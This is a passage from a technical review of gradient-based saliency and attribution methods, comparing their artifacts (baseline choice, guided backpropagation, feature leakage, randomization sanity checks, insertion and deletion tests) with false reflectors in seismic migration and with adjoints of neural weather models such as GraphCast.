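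They conclude that these maps show which information from the image the network used, rather than scoring the pixels. This is fair for the early layers, where the map reflects which filters responded. But the same filters respond whichever class the user asks about, so the map can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

LRP nevertheless does well in recent comparisons. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the LRP-γ version put the brightest point of the map on the object in 84 per cent of cases, against 79 per cent for SmoothGrad and 56 per cent for the plain gradient. LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions but keeps the negative ones, so the proof for non-negative matrices does not apply to it. However, a map that merely copies outlines can score well on this measure, as it can in the tetromino tests.

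*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) avoids that weakness by testing language models, whose input has no outlines for a map to copy. It examined 60 cases in which a model had failed a task, and changed the parts of the input that each method ranked highest. Changing the parts ranked highest by two variants of LRP fixed every failure, while using the plain gradient's ranking left some unfixed. This is better evidence for LRP than a score on photographs, but the variants were built for language models, so it is little evidence about the $z^+$-rule.

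Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2026), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, soften the ReLU's backward rule without dropping negative signals. An ordinary ReLU passes either all of the signal or none. If its input varied around $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, it would be open for a fraction $\Phi(z/\sigma)$ of the time, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The softened rule passes that fraction of the signal, which is 58 per cent for $z = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The method approximates in a single backward pass what SmoothGrad computes from many noisy copies of the input. It assumes that the ReLUs vary independently, which is not quite true because neighbouring filters share input pixels.

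On 1,000 photographs, the softened maps predicted the effect of large changes to the image much better than gradient maps did. They also differed between classes, unlike guided backpropagation maps, which suggests that discarding the sign does more harm than departing from the exact derivative.

### Black pixels and baselines

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients use the true derivative, but the multiplication can leave out pixels the network depends on. Suppose a network responds to dark pixels, with the score $f(x) = 1 - x$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A black pixel produces the highest possible score. The gradient is $-1$, but gradient times input is zero, and so is Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. With a white baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $(0 - 1)\times(-1) = 1$, the whole score.

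*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the effect on a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the animal stayed dark in the saliency map. In its medical example, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero it gets no credit for the prediction that the patient is in danger.

Multiplying the gradient by the input image can also add structure. If the gradient is pure speckle, its product with a photograph is bright where the photograph is bright and black where it is black. The object's outline then appears in the map even though the gradient doesn't contain it.

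Other baselines hide different pixels. A baseline of a single colour hides pixels of that colour. A blurred copy of the photograph hides smooth areas, because blurring barely changes them, and so favours edges and texture. A random image hides whichever pixels match it. Averaging over many random images evens this out, but users then have to choose which distribution to draw the images from.

The choice of baseline affects measured performance as well as appearance. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), Integrated Gradients was tested on the same network and 500 photographs with three baselines. It scored 0.156 on a faithfulness measure with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's proposed method, which restores coarse structure before fine detail on the way from the baseline to the image, varied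 only between 0.314 and 0.345.

The zeros in Integrated Gradients are correct, because the method divides up the difference in output between the baseline and the image, and a pixel that is the same in both cannot have caused any of it. But this defends the method only if the baseline represents missing information. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) points out that a network treats a black or grey patch as content like any other, although people see it as hiding something. Which image counts as empty therefore depends on the network.

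### The same network with shifted inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested how much a saliency map can change when the network's behaviour does not. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network that takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. Its first-layer biases are $b - w^\top m$ instead of $b$, which exactly cancels the shift $m$. The two networks have the same weights, and their outputs and gradients are the same for every image.

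The plain gradient and guided backpropagation maps stayed the same. Gradient times input changed because white is now 0 and black is $-1$, so the map is zero on the digit's white strokes and can show the black background. Integrated Gradients also changed when the baseline was all zeros, but not when it was a black image, because black moved from 0 to $-1$ along with the data.

The black baseline also failed when the shift varied from pixel to pixel. The researchers drew a cat, calculated the shift that would make gradient times input show the cat, and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed legible. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients then both showed a cat as the explanation for a digit.

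The experiment is a strong objection to gradient times input, which always measures from zero, regardless of what zero represents in the data. It is a weaker objection to Integrated Gradients, because the user can add the same shift to the baseline. The differences $x_i - x'_i$ and the gradients between the two images then do not change, and neither does the map. A baseline therefore has to undergo the same preprocessing as the image. Guided backpropagation passed the test even though its map hardly depends on the class, so passing is not evidence that a map explains the decision.

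### Wrong paths and missing paths

An altered backward rule corresponds to a wrong propagation operator in migration. With a misplaced salt boundary, RTM sends the recording along paths that the real waves did not take. Guided backpropagation sends the score back through a network in which many of the real connections are missing. Both produce clean, continuous features that more data would not remove. Setting every negative value to zero at each time step of a migration would do similar damage, because the arcs from neighbouring traces could no longer cancel and the image would fill with migration smiles.

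Unlike a wrong velocity model, though, an altered rule is a deliberate choice, because the exact gradient is always available.

Internal multiples have no direct counterpart in a gradient map. They become false reflectors because the recording contains waves that traveled along paths the migration operator leaves out, whereas backpropagation includes every path from a pixel to the score. If a pixel affects the score along one path with weights 2 and 3 and along another with weights 1 and $-4$, its gradient is $6 - 4 = 2$. The gradient in a deep network is the same kind of sum, and it includes paths through connections that skip layers.

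Some methods leave out paths on purpose. Satkiewicz and colleagues hold a transformer's attention weights fixed during the backward pass, although these weights also depend on the image. That can make a pixel in the saliency map too bright or too dark. But the backward pass starts from a single number rather than a recording, so it contains no stray echo for the method to misplace.

The baseline in Integrated Gradients resembles the starting model in full-waveform inversion, which sends back only the mismatch between simulated and recorded traces. A velocity model is a weaker match, because an image has no true baseline corresponding to the ground's true wave speed. If the starting model already contains a boundary with the right depth and contrast, the simulated echo equals the recorded one, so the boundary is missing from the gradient, just as black pixels are missing from a map with a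 black baseline. Geophysicists add the gradient's correction to the starting model, so the boundary remains in the result, but people who look at an Integrated Gradients map usually see only the difference from the baseline.

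## Gradient maps compared with known answers

Drilling a well can show that a reflector is false, but for most photographs nobody knows which pixels a correct saliency map should highlight. Researchers can create cases with known answers by training a network to imitate a physical calculation whose sensitivities follow from known equations, or by making test images in which one area contains no information. Most of these experiments use the plain gradient, so any false features cannot come from an altered backward rule or a baseline.

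### Surface waves

Some earthquake waves travel along the Earth's surface. The longer a surface wave's period, the deeper it reaches, so its speed at each period depends on rock at different depths. Seismologists can calculate how strongly each depth affects the speed at each period, and they call the resulting curve a sensitivity kernel. Because the kernel is a derivative, a network that predicts wave speeds from a profile of the rock should have the kernel as its gradient.

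Yu, Cai and Liu (2026) trained such a network in *Physical Sensitivity Kernels Can Emerge in Data-Driven Forward Models*, using synthetic profiles of the top 150 km and the speeds a conventional solver computed for them. The training data contained no kernels. The table compares the network's predictions with the solver's speeds, and its gradients with the theoretical kernels, for Rayleigh waves, which move the ground up and down, and Love waves, which move it sideways.

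| Period (seconds) | Rayleigh: prediction error | Rayleigh: cosine, correlation | Love: prediction error | Love: cosine, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 0.61% | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.67% | 0.98, 0.98 |
| 5–10 | 0.73% | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.56% | 0.98, 0.98 |
| 10–20 | 0.78% | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.62% | 0.98, 0.97 |
| 20–30 | 0.65% | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.84% | 0.97, 0.95 |
| 30–45 | 0.53% | 0.89, 0.79 | 0.73% | 0.94, 0.90 |
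| 45–60 | 0.34% | 0.82, 0.61 | 0.42% | 0.91, 0.79 |

The network predicted the speeds best at the longest periods, where its gradients were worst. The correlation fell further than the cosine because two mostly positive curves have a fairly high cosine whatever their shapes. For example, $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(3, 2, 1)$ have a cosine of 0.71 and a correlation of $-1$.

Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to the breadth of the long-period kernels. A long-period wave averages over a wide range of depths, so quite different profiles give nearly the same speed. A network can therefore predict that speed without weighting the depths correctly. Some gradients oscillated or had the wrong sign in the deeper rock.

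They also trained a network on profiles that always had a zone of slow rock in the upper mantle, then computed gradients for one profile with this network and with another trained on more varied profiles. The gradients of the network trained on varied profiles followed the kernels, whose peaks move deeper as the period grows. The other network's gradients had an extra peak that stayed near 70 km, within the depth range of the slow zone, as the period changed. Both networks received the same profile, so the extra peak must come from the training data.

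The false peak is identifiable by its fixed depth. In the separately migrated bins of a seismic survey, by contrast, real reflectors stay in place and false ones move.

### What the training data leave open

A network can predict perfectly and still have the wrong gradient. Suppose the wave speed $c$ at some period is the average of the rock speeds in two layers,

$$c = 0.5\,m_1 + 0.5\,m_2,$$

and the lower layer is 0.3 km/s slower than the upper one in every training profile. Then $m_2 = m_1 - 0.3$, and each of these formulas is also correct for the whole training set:

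$$c = m_1 - 0.15, \qquad c = m_2 + 0.15, \qquad c = 2m_1 - m_2 - 0.45.$$

Their gradients are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, while the true one is $(0.5, 0.5)$. In the training data, the layers always become faster or slower together, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data.

The starting weights can then determine the difference between the final weights. If a linear model trains by gradient descent on inputs with their averages subtracted, every update changes both weights by the same amount. Weights that start at $(0.3, -0.2)$ differ by 0.5, so they still differ by 0.5 when training ends at $(0.75, 0.25)$.

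Least-squares migration has a similar gap when part of the reflectivity produces no echo. The usual solution leaves that part out, whereas a trained network can contain an arbitrary value in the corresponding part.

Random starting weights could explain noise in a gradient, but not a peak that returns whenever the training profiles contain a slow zone. Yu and colleagues' experiment shows that the training set causes the peak, but not how.

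Even so, Yu and colleagues used the imperfect gradients in an inversion that started from rough profiles and recovered the main features of the true profiles from synthetic wave speeds. An inversion recomputes the misfit after every step, so it can correct for a gradient that points only roughly in the right direction, but someone who reads a single gradient as a picture of the Earth has no such correction.

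### GraphCast and a physical weather model

Weather forecasters use adjoints to trace a forecast back to the starting conditions and adjust those conditions until the forecast fits new observations. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) examines whether neural networks could supply these adjoints. It compares GraphCast, a forecasting network from Google DeepMind, with MPAS-A, a conventional model based on the equations of motion.

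GraphCast's adjoint passed the dot-product test, with the two sides agreeing to 15 digits. Small changes to the starting weather also changed the forecast almost exactly as the linearized network predicted, so the gradients correctly describe GraphCast.

Tian and colleagues then disturbed the west-to-east wind at a single point in a jet stream. Six hours later, the disturbance had spread downstream in both models, though with opposite signs at the core of the jet. GraphCast also had a strong disturbance at exactly the starting point, but MPAS-A did not. In a wind of 60 m/s, air travels about 1,300 km in six hours, so a disturbance that stays in place is hard to explain physically.

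The adjoints differed in the same way. Tian and colleagues computed how sensitive the temperature at one point was to the weather six hours earlier. In MPAS-A, the temperature sensitivity formed a wave pattern upstream of the point. GraphCast's temperature map had nothing upstream, only a bright spot at the point itself. Its wind map had an upstream pattern much like MPAS-A's, with some noise and another bright spot. Its humidity map also had an upstream pattern, but it was about ten times as strong as in MPAS-A. Vertical sections through the wind and humidity maps showed noise at many heights.

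GraphCast's design may explain part of this. The model computes the change in the weather over six hours and adds it to the current weather, so the derivative of each value with respect to its own earlier value starts at 1. The network would have to learn a derivative of $-1$ to cancel this and remove the bright spot. The design cannot explain the spots in the wind and humidity maps, which show the effect of one variable on another.

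Tian and colleagues also tested NeuralGCM, which calculates the large-scale flow from physical equations and uses neural networks for smaller processes such as cloud formation. Its sensitivities had a recognizable upstream pattern, but also noise at several heights, especially in temperature. The researchers suspect the noise comes from the networks.

MPAS-A is an imperfect reference because its adjoint covers the flow of air on the model's grid but omits processes such as convection and radiation, whose effects GraphCast's gradients include. Humidity affects temperature partly through those processes, so some of GraphCast's extra sensitivity to humidity may be real. The omission explains the bright spots less convincingly, because neither convection nor radiation would normally hold a disturbance in place in a jet stream.

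### Cyclone Xynthia and later storms

A comparison on a real storm, Cyclone Xynthia, which struck western Europe in February 2010, gave a more favourable result. A team led by Jorge Baño-Medina used the gradients of a forecasting network called SFNO to compute which features of the starting weather most affected the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. They then compared the results with those from the adjoint of a physical model. CW3E's *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), a summary from the team's research centre, reports that the patterns were consistent. When the team changed the starting weather along these patterns, by amounts typical of the uncertainty in weather data, the network's response also closely resembled the physical model's.

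*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reviews the comparison in more detail. Both methods identified the same narrow filament of moisture as the main driver of the storm, and their maps of temperature and north–south wind were also similar. The network's sensitivities were smoother than the physical ones.

The published maps use different colour scales, so they are better evidence of where the sensitivities are than of how strong they are. The variables don't match exactly either. For example, one temperature map shows air temperature and the other shows potential temperature, which corrects for pressure.

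*Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026), a later set of workshop slides, reports a correlation of at least 0.7 between machine-learning and physical adjoints in more than 100 cases, so Xynthia is unlikely to have been a lucky exception. But a correlation of 0.7 still leaves about half of the variation in one map unexplained by the other, and the slides do not show how the correlation varies between networks or weather variables.

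The choice of target may explain why Tian and colleagues found worse agreement. They took the gradient of the temperature at a single point, while the Xynthia study used the wind over a whole bay. The gradient of a regional average is the average of the gradients for each point in the region. Averaging partly cancels noise that differs from point to point, as stacking does, and spreads a bright spot at each point into a faint patch. A single-point target is therefore a harder test, and a good result for a region does not guarantee clean gradients for its individual points.

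Doyle and Lloveras also used GraphCast to compute five-day sensitivities for Storm Pedro, which caused flooding in France in February 2026. They consider such gradients valid for ten days or more, well beyond the range of physical adjoints, so there is nothing to compare them with at that range. Changing the starting weather according to the gradients strongly affected GraphCast's forecast, but that only confirms that the gradients describe GraphCast.

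Without a known answer, researchers have to judge whether a map makes meteorological sense. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, did this for a network trained directly on weather observations. The longer its forecast of air pressure in Ireland, the further west its sensitivities lay, as expected in a region whose storms come from the west. Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, similarly found a plausible influence of upstream weather on their own network's errors. This check can miss false features, since GraphCast's wind map also had a plausible upstream pattern.

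### A reference that matches the training data

GraphCast and MPAS-A differ in their grids, variables and physical processes, so their maps could differ even if GraphCast had learned its gradient well. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by taking the training data and the adjoint from the same simulation.

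They simulated a fluid heated from below and cooled from above, in which warm plumes rise and cool ones sink. They trained four networks on 50 runs and tested them on 20 others. They then computed gradients of the predicted average temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead. All four networks forecast well, with an average error below about 12 per cent even after 100 steps, but their gradients differed greatly.

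| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative error of gradient | Cosine with adjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | about 0.3 |

Three of the four networks had a relative error above 1, which is the error a blank map would have. The adjoint showed a continuous band, mostly of one sign, along the path of the fluid that later entered the target region. In the Swin Transformer's map, the band broke up into positive and negative patches, which were too strong near the target and largely missing further along the path.

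When Chen and colleagues changed the starting state by a finite amount, each network's forecast changed almost exactly as its own gradient predicted. Warming the fluid at a bright patch does change the Swin Transformer's forecast, so the patch reflects what that network learned and is not an artifact of the method. The error is to assume that the real fluid responds the same way.

Changing the training might remove such a patch, but a better attribution method would not. Chen and colleagues suggest including sensitivities in the training but have not yet tested this.

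A gradient map that only has to describe the network has no counterpart to a wrong velocity model in migration. But a forecaster who uses the gradient to find the origin of a storm is treating the network as a model of the atmosphere. The network then takes the place of the velocity model, and anything it has learned wrongly can put a false feature on the map. Tian and colleagues warn that, with GraphCast's adjoint, a single observation could lead to unrealistic changes to the forecast's starting conditions far from where the observation was made.

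### Good forecasts with poor gradients

A single network's gradient can be least accurate where its forecasts are best. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network on the Lorenz system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. The system's state circles within one of two lobes and sometimes crosses to the other. The network's typical forecast error was 0.67 per cent, and the exact derivatives were known from the equations.

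The gradients agreed best with those derivatives in the region between the lobes, where the forecasts were worst. A tiny disturbance there can determine which lobe the state enters, so a network with a wrong gradient would forecast badly, and training would correct the gradient. Inside the lobes, disturbances hardly grow, so a wrong gradient reduces accuracy only slightly.

The measure of agreement may exaggerate this contrast. It is based on the cosine between the network's derivatives and the true ones, which the largest derivative dominates. If the true derivatives in two directions are 10 and 1 and the network's are 10 and $-1$, the cosine is still 0.98, but it falls to zero if both true derivatives are 1 and the network gets the sign of one wrong.

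Higgs and colleagues also made references for other attribution methods by putting the exact derivatives into the formulas for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, excluding one variant of LRP, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference for another type of method. An Integrated Gradients map can therefore differ from a physical adjoint without being wrong, because the two measure different quantities.

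### Blocks without information

Researchers can use physical references to test whether a network has learned the right sensitivities. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests whether the gradient highlights the part of an image that determines its class. Each image in the paper's BlockMNIST dataset has two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same kind of line pattern whatever the class. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

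The networks classified 99.99 per cent of the test images correctly, and blanking out the line pattern changed almost none of their answers. Yet the gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients then highlighted the digit and little of the line pattern. This is strong evidence for leakage, because the only change was that the blocks' positions no longer varied.

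Their simplified model has ten inputs. In each example, one of the first five inputs is $+1$ or $-1$, which gives the class, and all the others are zero. The score

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

classifies every example correctly, and its gradient is 1 for the first five inputs and 0 for the rest. If $x_1 = 1$ determines the class, the map still highlights $x_2$ to $x_5$ just as brightly. Shah and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, a classifier with the largest possible safety margin can have this kind of gradient. In their experiment, a network with 10,000 hidden units also gave all five inputs equal weight.

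In attribution, feature leakage is the closest counterpart to the semicircle that migration produces from a single spike, because the gradient highlights every place where a digit could have changed the score.

The gradient may still describe the network correctly in BlockMNIST. Blanking out the line pattern left the predicted classes unchanged, but it may have changed the scores behind them. In the ten-input model, raising $x_2$ slightly does raise the score. The map is misleading only if it is read as showing which part of the image determined its class.

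Gradient times input would give the correct answer to that question in the ten-input model, because the unused inputs are zero. It does not have this advantage in BlockMNIST, because the lines in the uninformative block have nonzero pixels.

Shah and colleagues had no known answer for ordinary photographs, so they retrained networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest. On the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients when the images kept fewer than 40 per cent of their pixels. On images of house numbers, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful, and on pictures of clothing, ranking pixels by gradient worked about as well as ranking them at random. These results are harder to interpret than those from BlockMNIST, because a retrained network can also learn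 from the shape of the blanked-out area, which the original network never saw.

Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network so that small changes no longer affect its answer, largely removed the leakage. The ten-input model shows why this can help. If every input may change by up to 0.35, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment, the simple sum can fall from 1 to $1 - 5 \times 0.35 = -0.75$, which gives the wrong class. A network that ignores the first 0.5 of each input's size still gives the right class under the same changes, because the informative input still contributes 0.15 and the other four contribute nothing. Its gradient on the original example is $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ for the first five inputs, with no leakage.

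The cleaner map, however, comes from a different network. Someone who has to explain the decisions of a network already in use cannot assume that a map from a retrained version also explains them.

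## Tests that separate artifacts from real features

Most seismic images and saliency maps have no known correct version to compare against, so anyone who suspects that a feature is an artifact has to test it indirectly. Geophysicists can migrate pure noise, simulate recordings from the finished image, compare partial images before stacking them, or drill. Each of these tests has a close counterpart for saliency maps, but a test and its counterpart often miss different errors.

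### Migrating noise and randomizing networks

If a geophysicist replaces the recorded traces with random noise and repeats the processing, every layer in the result is false. Yilmaz used this test to expose the layers that a narrow aperture creates, and Ursenbach and Bancroft did the same for trim statics. But noise contains no echoes, so the test cannot reveal internal multiples or velocity errors, which put real echoes in the wrong place.

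The noise should have the same frequencies as the field data. In Ursenbach and Bancroft's formula, lengthening the pulse from 0.03 to 0.06 seconds raises the correlation between stacked noise and pilot from 0.82 to 0.86, so noise with too few low frequencies makes trim statics look safer than they are. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) describes a similar problem in genomics, where the choice of random comparison can determine the conclusion.

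A saliency map depicts a network, so the closest equivalent check for attribution methods randomizes the network instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until no trained weights remained. They compared the map at each stage with the original using rank correlation (with and without the signs of the pixel values), the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and the correlation between histograms of edge directions (HOG). They tested Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

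The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. The guided backpropagation maps stayed the same throughout, and so did the guided Grad-CAM maps, which are made by multiplying the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. Randomizing one layer at a time gave similar results.

With several blocks of Inception v3 randomized, maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird. Their rank correlation with the original maps stayed high for absolute values but fell to zero almost at once for signed values. The difference arises because both methods multiply by the image. Suppose 80 per cent of an image's pixels are black (value 0) and the rest are white (value 1). Multiplying it by two unrelated sets of random gradients gives two maps that are zero at the same pixels. The rank correlation of these maps is 0.98 for absolute values and zero for signed values.

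In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of the digit and clothing images, then trained networks to memorize the shuffled labels with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Such a network performs no better than chance on new images. Its Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of a normally trained network. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and the digit remained visible in the Integrated Gradients maps.

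Even the exact gradient of an untrained network can show outlines. Suppose the input is the row of pixels $(0,0,0,0,1,1,1,1)$ and a filter subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. If the score is the sum of the outputs after a ReLU, only the two outputs at the step are positive, and the gradient is $(0,0,-1,-1,1,1,0,0)$. The map highlights the edge because the network's score is sensitive to the pixels there.

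### When a good map fails the test

A saliency map can stay much the same for a legitimate reason when the network's weights are randomized. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. They built tasks in which the two should respond differently. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, and only one determined the label.

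Guided backpropagation passed Yona and Greenfeld's test. Its maps for the trained network highlighted only the relevant object, while its maps for a random network highlighted both objects. The evidence is example maps compared by eye, but it shows that the method's maps can depend on training. This is consistent with the finding that they hardly change with the class, because the test compared different networks, not different classes in one network.

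Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking saliency methods by how much their maps change when the network's weights are randomized. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers would get an almost perfect score. Noise in gradient maps raises their scores in the same way, but to a lesser degree.

They also show that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If a patch of lawn has no effect on the lower layers' output, random weights above them can't make the network's output depend on it. Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to remain important. When random weights make one group of responses raise the next layer's sum, another group of the same size but a tenth as strong has only about a 3 per cent chance of raising it at least as much. In networks with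 connections that skip layers, part of the signal bypasses the randomized weights.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map, but not which of two passing methods is better. That seems right, and it does not undermine the strongest original finding, that guided backpropagation maps did not change even when every weight was random.

### Revised randomization tests

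*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revisions of the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). One, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomizes the network's layers from the bottom up. Gradient methods did worse on this test, and the largest gap in structural similarity (SSIM) between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

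Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the pixel values of each map into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative increase after full randomization:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map of the random network. Noise no longer gives a method an automatic advantage, because a map that was already noisy has little room to become more complex. But a histogram ignores where the pixels are, so a map that keeps the dog's outline and merely gains noise can also score well. No method came out best across the four combinations of network and dataset.

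Top-down tests remain common, and their results are easy to overinterpret. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied one to a crop-disease classifier, using 40 images of apple leaves. The table gives the rank correlation with the original map.

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the late middle blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
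| Also the middle blocks | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Also the early middle blocks | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that image structure unrelated to what the classifier learned determines much of the SmoothGrad map. The 0.81 figure doesn't support this, because most of the network still had its trained weights. The relevant figure is the 0.26 measured with the whole network randomized, which is not far above Grad-CAM's 0.18. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a result that needs the same caution. It randomized the last three layers of VGG-16, and SplitLRP's maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00. Those layers hardly affect the maps, but the convolutional layers may.

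*GNN-VIEW* (2026) randomizes all the weights of a weather network at once, using five random seeds. It also compares the maps from the trained and random networks with the input, which helps identify structure that the saliency method copies from it. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did well in these tests.

Comparing trained networks with random ones can also measure how much of a saliency map comes from the architecture. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studied networks that plan delivery routes, and altered the location that each map ranked highest. This changed a trained network's decision about 1.7 times as often as a random network's with one design, and about 3.5 times as often or more with the others. The architecture therefore accounts for a larger part of the first design's saliency.

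*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends random networks as a standard comparison for all kinds of explanation. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found "active" regions because it tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 independent points and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, about 500 would look active by chance.

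Recomputing a saliency map with random weights exposes structure that comes from the image or the architecture, including the grid caused by strides. The test does not detect suppressor variables, shortcuts or feature leakage, because these arise from training. Their effects on the map change when the weights are randomized, so the map passes.

### Predicting the recording from the image

A simulation can turn a migrated image back into recordings. If the simulated traces contain an echo that the survey did not record, something in the image is false. The five-event image of a single reflector fails this test because it produces a seven-sample trace, while the recorded echo had three samples. To test one reflector in an image, a geophysicist can delete it and simulate again. If the new traces match the recordings at least as well as before, the data don't require that reflector.

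The check is only as reliable as the simulation. In the earlier example, the internal multiple arrives at 1.8 seconds, and migration images it as a false boundary at 2,500 m. A simulation in which waves reflect only once can reproduce that echo only if the boundary is present, so deleting the boundary makes the fit worse and the check wrongly supports keeping it. A simulation that includes repeated reflections produces the echo without the boundary.

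The saliency-map checks closest to seismic tests edit the image and rerun the network. Deletion tests remove the highest-ranked pixels first, and insertion tests add them first. FORGrad's faithfulness score combines the two. Both tests use the network itself, so they need no approximate simulation, but the edited images may not resemble the ones the network was trained on.

Suppose a dog raises a network's score by 3, and hard straight edges lower it by 2 because they belonged to buildings in the training photographs. Covering a patch of empty lawn with a black square adds such edges and lowers the score by 2, although the lawn contributed nothing to the original score. Covering pixels with a blurred copy of the photograph avoids the hard edges but barely changes smooth areas. ROAD, a test that Domeniconi and colleagues recommend, blends the missing pixels into their surroundings and adds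 a little noise.

Some metrics give high scores to maps that contain no information. Average Drop multiplies the photograph by the map and measures how much the class probability falls. A map of ones leaves the photograph unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried a map with the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. It scored about as well as real attribution methods on Average Drop, but poorly on ROAD. However, ROAD uses only the ranking of the pixels, so it cannot distinguish a map with one strong highlight from a nearly flat one with the same ranking.

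Retraining is another way to avoid unfamiliar images. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR), which deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training image and trains a new classifier on what remains. A large fall in accuracy means that the deleted pixels contained information the new classifier could not get from the rest. But a correct map can fail this test. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A correct map highlights the first, ROAR deletes it, and the new network learns to use the second, so accuracy doesn't fall.

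### Pathway rerouting

An edited image can also produce the right score for the wrong reason. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) demonstrates this with EQO, which searches directly for the pixel order with the highest insertion score. Its maps are scattered fragments, yet they score far higher than those of established methods.

To find out how the network reached these scores, they identified the channels (grids of filter responses) that supported its prediction on the original photograph. They switched off channels near the end of the network one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with these channels off. The ratio of the new score to the old one is $\rho$. If a map's pixels raise the score through the original channels, $\rho$ should be low.

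| Method, on VGG-16 | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, strict | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, relaxed | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 |

EQO kept 79 per cent of its score when the channels behind the original prediction were switched off, an effect Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. Switching off an equal number of random channels barely changed any method's score, so the number of missing channels does not explain the drop for the other methods. Rerouting resembles the false boundary at 2,500 m, which reproduces the data along a path the real wave did not take.

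In an even simpler test, EQO started from an all-black image. On every network tested, it still found patterns that made the network predict the requested class in at least 92.8 per cent of cases. ClipGrad reduces the problem by blocking search steps that would push the network's internal responses further from their original values. The strict version cut the rate to 0.1 per cent.

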